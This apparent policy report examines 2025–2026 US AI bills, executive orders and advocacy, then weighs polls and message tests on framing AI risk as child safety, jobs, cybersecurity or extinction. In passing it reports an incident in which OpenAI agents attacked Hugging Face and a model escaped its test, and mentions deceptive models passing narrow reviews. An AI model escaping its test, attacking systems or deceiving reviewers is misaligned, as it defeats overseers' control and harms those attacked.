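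| American AI Security Act | Serious cyber threats and chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Compulsory review before release, lasting 30 days with a possible 30 more | NSA reviews, Commerce writes the rules | In two House committees |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity | Pause on advanced development until safety rules exist, ban on superintelligence, prison terms | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | In committee in both houses |

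The FRONTIER Act is the broadest of the bipartisan bills. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Auditors would assess the largest developers continuously. The legislative tracker BillTrack50 reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's release, and also its development, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face incident happened during development, so this power would cover that stage. Another tracker, PolicyRisk, reports that the bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. California's SB 53 uses similar figures, and a draft bill from Anthropic would set the threshold at 50 casualties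 or $1 billion.

The bill's preemption of state laws is still unsettled. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented the original limits on the states as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws, while Trahan's revision would let stricter state laws stand. She published an outline on 19 November but has not published the new text. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would also allow stricter state laws.

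Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, contains the strongest testing requirement. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. They would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its own deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on whether the agency had enough staff to finish reviews on time, especially if developers again released six models in three months.

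This bill would give advocates compulsory testing and something close to a veto, but the review would examine only whether a model could help with cyber threats or weapons. The Romney framework of 2024 had the same gap. The deceptive model would pass this compulsory review too, and its developer could truthfully advertise that the NSA had examined it.

The bill to ban superintelligence that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September is the exception, because it states the danger directly. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a pause on models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new department had the staff and rules to supervise them. The bill is the only measure in the table designed to slow the whole industry. It has almost none of the advantages of a security bill, since it has no existing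 agency behind it and its penalties include up to 20 years in prison.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Outside auditors would be an improvement if they could publish their findings, but no court can enforce the accord.

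The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, launched on 19 November, cannot bind anyone. Its members plan to draft and endorse bills, and to call in developers and officials for briefings after serious incidents. Whitesides said Washington too often presents AI policy as a "false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI, though Casar is a founding member, as is Obernolte. A group this mixed can probably agree on incident reports and shutdown switches, but would find it harder to agree on whether anyone should build superintelligence.

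### What cybersecurity offered advocates

Concern about cybersecurity produced results quickly. The administration signed an order about two months after the release of Mythos, having rejected most AI regulation for more than a year. Child safety groups have had more public support for longer, yet Congress has still not passed their main bills. However, the quick results were a voluntary order and an unenforceable accord, and the cybersecurity bills that would bind companies are also still in Congress.

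Concern about cybersecurity also brought Republican support. Moran and Lawler backed bills that would let federal officials stop or delay a company's product. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) counted seven Republicans among the caucus's 26 founding members and called this notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Some of them might have supported AI rules anyway to protect children or jobs. But a threat to hospitals and power grids lets Republicans support intervention as defence without changing their minds about regulation in general.

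The NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would run the kill switch system for Homeland Security, already employ people who understand software attacks, while a new department would first have to find them. But Gottheimer has urged Congress to make sure that CISA has enough staff and money for its existing work, and Senate appropriators want to protect its staffing in next year's budget. Giving such an agency the power to shut down a frontier model would not by itself provide the staff who can judge when to do so.

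The first drawback is secrecy, because outside researchers cannot check whether the NSA has set its threshold in the right place or applies it equally to every company. Hiding the tasks themselves makes sense, since attackers could learn from them and developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. But that does not explain why the order sets no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that such choices would let officials pick winners and losers, and that companies left out might be less prepared for new attacks. The kill switch bill would also exempt companies' confidential reports from freedom of information laws.

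Intelligence agencies are also awkward regulators. The NSA defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it has a use for the models it would assess, and might see an opportunity in one that alarms CISA. The two aims need not always conflict, but outsiders would have no way of knowing when they did. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This is true of reviews based on secret intelligence, but much less true of reviews for deception, where independent researchers have done some of the most useful work and a clearance would not help them much.

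Some measures went beyond the narrowest definition of danger. The June order covered only hacking, while the July kill switch bill covered concealment and unintended goals, and Trahan's revision would add AI systems that help build their successors. But in November, four months after the Hugging Face attack, the American AI Security Act returned to hackers and weapons. Where legislators gave the work to the NSA, the list of risks narrowed to those the agency already knew about.

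Any change to the law will depend partly on who controls the next Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Lau and colleagues report that from January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

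Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, wants a vote on the kill switch bill before this Congress ends on 3 January. The next House will be friendlier to the bill, but the president, who withdrew a voluntary order after a telephone call, would still have to sign it.

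## Whether borrowed frames persuade better than stating the extinction risk directly

Advocates who present AI safety as child protection or defence against hackers usually assume that few people would listen if they said directly that AI might kill everyone. The laws and orders of 2023 to 2026 cannot confirm this, because hardly anyone put both arguments to the same legislators. Better evidence comes from message tests, in which pollsters and academics have shown people different arguments about AI and recorded their responses. A few have tried something similar with legislators.

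The results seem to conflict, mainly because the tests measured different things. Agreement means people endorse a claim or policy when asked. Salience is how much an issue matters to them compared with other issues. Willingness to act covers actions such as signing a petition or writing to a representative, and votes are what politicians ultimately count. A voter can agree that AI threatens humanity but worry more about the rent, never contact a senator, and vote for the usual party.

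### What people agree with

Polls show little resistance to the direct message. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, and 70 percent did. The AI Policy Institute, a polling group that favours stricter rules on AI, commissioned the poll.

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the results of the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. Eighty-four percent thought the risk of losing control of AI was serious and wanted Congress to make sure somebody dealt with it. Eighty-two percent did not want companies to build AI smarter than humans until they could show they controlled it, and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch. Democrats and Republicans differed by at most five points on each of these questions.

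All three were statements to agree or disagree with, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, such as one supporting off switches. The institute's questions that made voters choose between two policies are more informative. Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78 percent to 8. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's also beat no regulation, by 63 to 17, but lost to mandatory standards by 66 to 21. Most voters seem to accept that AI could escape control, but they prefer a milder policy than the halt that many people who give this warning want.

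In the survey, 71 percent of respondents supported compulsory safety testing before release, but only 59 percent supported testing the most capable models for national security purposes. Republicans supported national security testing more than Democrats did, by 65 percent to 56, but 72 percent of Republicans supported compulsory safety testing. The two questions differed in more than their label, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. Still, it suggests that advocates don't need to mention security to get Republicans to agree to testing.

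The institute wrote its own questions and recruited people through online panels. The standards it offered were meant to prevent both bioweapons and AI that evades human control, so it's unclear which danger people had in mind. It also ran the survey two months after Anthropic announced Mythos and a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Two studies from 2026 examined whether hearing the argument that AI could cause extinction changes people's views. In March that year, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 audience members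 gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent.

That jump is partly an effect of the answer categories, which were up to 20 points wide. The average rose by only six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Still, the talk did not put newcomers off. Of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The respondents had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and they answered the second set of questions just after listening to one of the two researchers. Their average estimate was also far above the 5 percent median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

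The other study has a more neutral origin because it was publicly funded and mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. Despite the articles' subject, the evidence on whether readers had become more worried about losing control was inconclusive. Lower confidence in testing is awkward for advocates, because testing is the measure they have come closest to getting. It could lead readers to support stronger measures or to give up on regulation altogether, and the study did not measure which.

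### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

A common objection to stating the extinction risk directly is that it makes people care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested this in three online experiments in the United States and Britain (Hoes and Gilardi 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). The experiments had over 10,000 participants, according to DIZH, a research programme of Zurich's universities. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophe, while others read about present harms or about benefits.

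Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more throughout. The University of Zurich quoted Gilardi as concluding that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". This is the largest experiment on stating the risk directly, and neither researcher works for a group that campaigns on extinction. The result removes one respectable reason for not mentioning extinction, the worry that it would distract people from present harms.

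But the experiment measured how individuals felt after reading a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people describe AI, notes that the experiment doesn't show what happens to institutions. A ministry with one team has to choose which risk to work on, even if readers can worry about both. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias from its remit because a minister decided it should, which required no change in public concern.

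### How much people care

The direct message attracted little lasting public attention, at least until late 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined worldwide Google searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" rose from almost nothing to a peak when the 2023 statement came out, but soon fell back. The Bletchley Park summit hardly affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death and searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply.

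Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to make the public more aware of AI's risks, and the paper argues for a particular strategy. Its search data are only weak evidence. People who are worried about extinction may search for other terms, and a burst of searches after a suicide shows that a story is in the news but doesn't show a lasting change in what people want from government. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that searches are a limited proxy for public concern.

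Surveys support this. In June 2025 the foundation questioned about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In early 2026 Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues in the United States, although AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Blue Rose, which advises Democrats, also found that 79 percent of Americans worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI.

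In the exit poll of November 2026, most voters said that AI and data centres mattered to their vote. Some people oppose data centres because of their effect on electricity bills, so the poll shows that AI has become an election issue, but not that its more extreme dangers have.

### What people say they would do

The best-known evidence for borrowed frames is a message test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans. On each of 15 screens, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This avoids the usual problem of people rating everything as important.

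Messages about jobs came first and messages about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People were more likely to reject than to choose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk came last overall but fourth of six among 18-to-24-year-olds, which contradicts the abstract's claim that it came last in every demographic group.

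This is a real disadvantage for the direct message, but a ranking can't show how large it is. One of the 18 messages would have come last whether all of them or none of them would have persuaded people to sign a petition. Each theme also had only three messages. One in the mental health group, about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. Without it, mental health would have scored about zero, meaning that people chose and rejected the other two equally often. Better-written messages might also have raised the score for existential risk, or lowered it further.

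Nobody in the test signed anything. The researchers' own focus groups also raise a doubt about jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected them with politics, and they tended to think it was up to them to retrain. Jobs may therefore be the subject people most readily say would move them, but a poor one for getting them to write to Congress.

The message people like best in a survey may not get the most signatures. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue with 14,779 people, then measured their opinions and their behaviour, including signing real petitions and giving money to charity. The chatbots changed both, but the researchers found no correlation between how much they changed attitudes and how much they changed behaviour. The study tested persuasion by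 chatbots, and written campaign messages may work differently.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the failure of extinction messages with three ideas from psychology. People defend themselves against reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more with things that relate to their own lives. The first comes from terror management theory, and Many Labs 4, a large international replication project, failed to reproduce one of that theory's best-known effects. The third is more persuasive, because most parents can imagine a child confiding in a chatbot, while few people can picture how software would end the human race. Trippenbach and colleagues admit they have no direct evidence that any of the three explains reactions to AI.

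### An example of the danger

If people find the extinction risk unpersuasive because extinction is hard to imagine, an actual incident should help persuade them. The consultancy Engagious got an opportunity to test this by chance. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes tests in late July 2026 and again in August with groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each sentence.

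In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. By the second round, the details of the Hugging Face attack had come out, so Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's model had escaped from its test. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and the idea of a future catastrophe no longer seemed like fearmongering to them.

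Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. The Hugging Face story comes next, then future catastrophes, including AI that threatens people by itself, and finally proposed laws. This sequence combines the two approaches, using borrowed concerns to gain the audience's trust before stating the direct concern openly.

The evidence for it is weak. Engagious gives no sample size, scores or sponsor, and it calls the favoured script "pro-safety". Between rounds, it also replaced a complaint that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have contributed. A dial also records approval in the moment, which is closer to agreement than to willingness to act.

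Participants in the first round supported six policies, including government tests, incident reports and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The extinction argument may therefore be unnecessary for those measures. But Engagious did not ask about slowing the industry down or stopping a class of models. Advocates would most need the direct argument for these measures, because they would cost a lot and would be hard to justify by harm to children or lost privacy.

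### Votes

The closest thing to a test of votes is a survey from the Institute for Family Studies, the conservative group that also defended state chatbot laws. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, many of them in five Republican states and Michigan. They told each person about a candidate, randomly choosing the candidate's party (Democratic or Republican) and position on AI, and asked whether the position would make the person more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

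Candidates who wanted AI companies to be liable for harm to children gained support among both Trump and Harris voters. Those who wanted to limit state regulation generally did not, and in Louisiana and Michigan they would have lost Republican votes. Toscano and Stone advise readers to treat such answers cautiously, since people are bad at predicting their own votes. The institute had also campaigned against preemption. The experiment shows that child safety is popular, but not that it persuades voters better than extinction risk, which no candidate in it talked about.

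Another of their questions, about when an AI company should face major fines or penalties, comes closer to a comparison. Seventy percent of voters said it should if its product persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70 percent if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69 percent if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Child safety, misuse and loss of control did about equally well when the question described each as a specific event with a victim. A power cut is much smaller than extinction, but the result, together with the Hugging Face finding, suggests that loss of control is a good subject for a message and that people reject abstraction.

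Messages about jobs, the strongest theme in Trippenbach's test, also appear to win votes. Blue Rose tested more than a thousand political videos between January 2025 and March 2026 and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. Its example message promises a new job to anyone who loses one to AI, with a protected income of up to $250,000, free healthcare and secure housing. A government could keep these promises without testing any frontier models.

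### Experiments with legislators

Legislators hear more arguments than most voters and have staff to sort them. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the only large field experiment on legislators, run in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Each office received one of six versions of the email. It told a story, offered expert information or only described the think tank, and it presented AI as a matter of either economic and international competition or ethics.

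Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent, a difference too small to show that stories work better. Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending an online seminar. The stories included one about the growing rivalry between the United States and China and one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, whom a facial recognition system had misidentified. The ethics frame did as well as the competition frame in both parties, although Schiff and Schiff had expected the competition frame to do better because politicians talk about innovation so often.

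The experiment measured attention rather than votes, and the clicks may have come from politicians' assistants. It also compared two established ways of talking about AI, neither of which was about extinction. Even so, it is the best evidence against the common belief that American politicians only listen when someone mentions China, because a good account of one man's arrest interested them as much.

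Legislators also take cues from the public. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million public tweets on AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 by members of Congress. When the public talked more about AI, Congress tended to do so afterwards. This held for AI in general and for its effect on the economy, but not for ethics, which included safety, bias, privacy and human rights. Schiff calls this a correlation. The finding supports choosing jobs as a theme, but tweets from before the pandemic are a poor guide to a Congress that has since had to think about Mythos and Hugging Face.

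A borrowed frame may also bring partisan conflict. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 legislative offices in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and did case studies of laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Only about 2 percent of the offices they contacted replied. They found that early AI bills often won support from both parties because nobody yet knew which party owned the issue. Sponsors could attach AI to whichever policy field offered the least resistance, a tactic Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping.

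They identify four things that can set the parties against each other: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who speaks for the bill and which field it belongs to. A bill on AI in policing, for example, revives decades of argument about policing. Bipartisan support became harder to keep as lobbying grew more coordinated and legislators moved from studies to restrictions. These findings favour borrowing from fields where the parties agree, such as child safety, but they also give some support to stating the extinction risk directly, because neither party has a long-held position on machines that resist their operators. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the widest partisan gap was 11 points, on export controls, and the gap on whether to build AI smarter than humans before anyone can control it was one point.

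### The case for saying it plainly

In a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares urged people who fear extinction to say so, including those in AI policy who have learned to talk about smaller concerns. He argued that listeners judge an idea partly by how the speaker treats it, so extinction sounds like a normal subject when someone mentions it calmly and an embarrassing one when they mention it with an embarrassed laugh. His evidence was mainly his own conversations with officials, who had been more receptive than his colleagues expected.

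MIRI had adopted a similar policy in its communications strategy of May 2024. It aimed to convince the major powers to stop the development of frontier models worldwide, and its staff thought that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them. A group that wants safety tests can get them by appealing to child protection or cybersecurity. But no crisis that governments already recognise would lead them to shut down all frontier development, so a borrowed frame has little to offer MIRI.

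ControlAI has carried out the most practical test of stating the risk directly. Its backers include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Its staff ask British parliamentarians for a meeting, explain the danger of superintelligence and invite them to sign a statement. Andrea Miotti, its founder, wrote in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that the group briefs lawmakers "without mincing words". It had briefed more than 200 parliamentarians by January 2026, and 279 lawmakers in several countries by March.

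California Insider's *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* reported, from ControlAI's own count, that the British campaign passed 100 supporting lawmakers in the week of 11 December 2025. By 5 May 2026 it had 125, after just over 160 meetings. They include a former minister for AI and a former defence secretary. Thirty-two sit in the devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster. The Westminster supporters are split almost equally between the two houses, so they include about 7 percent of MPs.

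A lawmaker who lends a name and photograph to a campaign shows more commitment than someone who agrees with a pollster. The number of signatures per meeting is also impressive, though lawmakers who accept such a meeting are likely to be sympathetic already. The meetings seem to have mattered more than public pressure. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an analysis on a forum about doing good effectively, estimates that more than 10,000 emails from the public produced only five to ten supporters.

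ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which its supporters signed, is milder than what the group wants. It recalls the extinction warning by scientists and company heads, but adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI, but does not ask for a ban. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that the group first made parliamentarians aware of the problem and raised the case for prohibition as they came to understand it better. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that ControlAI is also campaigning, with the peer Luciana Berger in the lead, for Britain to formally recognise AI as a security threat. The most successful direct campaign therefore also borrows a frame, although,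 unlike a campaign on bioweapons, it still presents superintelligence as the threat.

The campaign has produced two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres in an AI emergency, which ControlAI says more than ten MPs support. Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI drafted, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills by individual members very rarely become law. None of this is binding yet. ControlAI did not randomly assign members to hear about extinction or cyberattacks, so nobody knows how many would have signed after a different briefing.

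### Indirect appeals and their remedies

Trippenbach and colleagues still want to address the danger of extinction. They argue that public anger over chatbots and suicide can produce compulsory testing, outside audits, liability and whistleblower protection, which governments can later use against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how air quality, wildlife and energy security became a single cause, the environment. They expect the plan to fail unless campaigners keep connecting each harm to the need for wider rules, and they warn that a shallow result, such as age limits on chatbots, could satisfy the public too soon.

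The first chatbot laws look much like that shallow result. This doesn't show that the plan was wrong, since the laws might have been no better with extinction in the title, and campaigners had little time to make the connection that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. To make it, they would eventually have to tell parents that the same companies may lose control of their systems. An indirect campaign can postpone that message, but it can't go further than child safety without it.

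MIRI and Trippenbach's group disagree less about the evidence than they seem to, because they mostly want to reach different people. A mass movement needs millions of people to care enough to act, and the October 2025 test is evidence against opening with extinction when addressing them. ControlAI needed the attention of a few hundred people, each for one meeting with time for questions, and Soares's audience at Harvard listened for an hour. The extinction message did worst in the test as one sentence among four on a screen, but it may do well when somebody has time to explain it.

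### Does hiding a motive cost trust?

Some who favour candour also warn that people will stop trusting advocates if they discover that the advocates hid their main reason. None of the tests measured this, because researchers recorded reactions to messages but never told participants afterwards what the senders really feared.

Leading with one true reason is different from concealing a more important one. Members of political coalitions routinely have different reasons for the same vote, and few people would call the Republican governors who opposed the moratorium on state AI laws dishonest for caring about states' rights as well as children. In 2023, Amodei openly told senators that dealing with nearer dangers would partly be practice for later ones, and this did him no obvious harm.

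Concealment is also hard to keep up. Grants are often public, journalists look into them, and Trippenbach and colleagues published their whole strategy. Politico reported on Open Philanthropy's congressional fellows in October 2023, and President Biden still signed his executive order that month. This is weak evidence that exposure isn't fatal. A borrowed frame also may not prevent suspicion, as the remark about "doomers" and Trump's draft order on cybersecurity showed.

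Being candid about the risk doesn't guarantee trust either. Musk, Altman and Amodei had all said publicly that AI might be catastrophic, but the conservatives in the first Engagious round were unimpressed. People also judge who is speaking and what that person stands to gain.

Borrowing a frame is likely to hurt advocates most with their allies, because allies give something in return. Bereaved parents who saw chatbot rules traded for frontier rules would have even more reason to feel used if they learned only afterwards that a group's main fear was extinction. Officials who rely on an adviser to judge which danger is greater are in a similar position.

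Researchers could test the effect on the public fairly cheaply. They would show several groups the same appeal for a child safety law, telling one group at the outset that the campaigners mainly fear extinction and letting another find out afterwards from a newspaper report. They would then ask everyone to sign a real petition for a second law, this one on frontier models.
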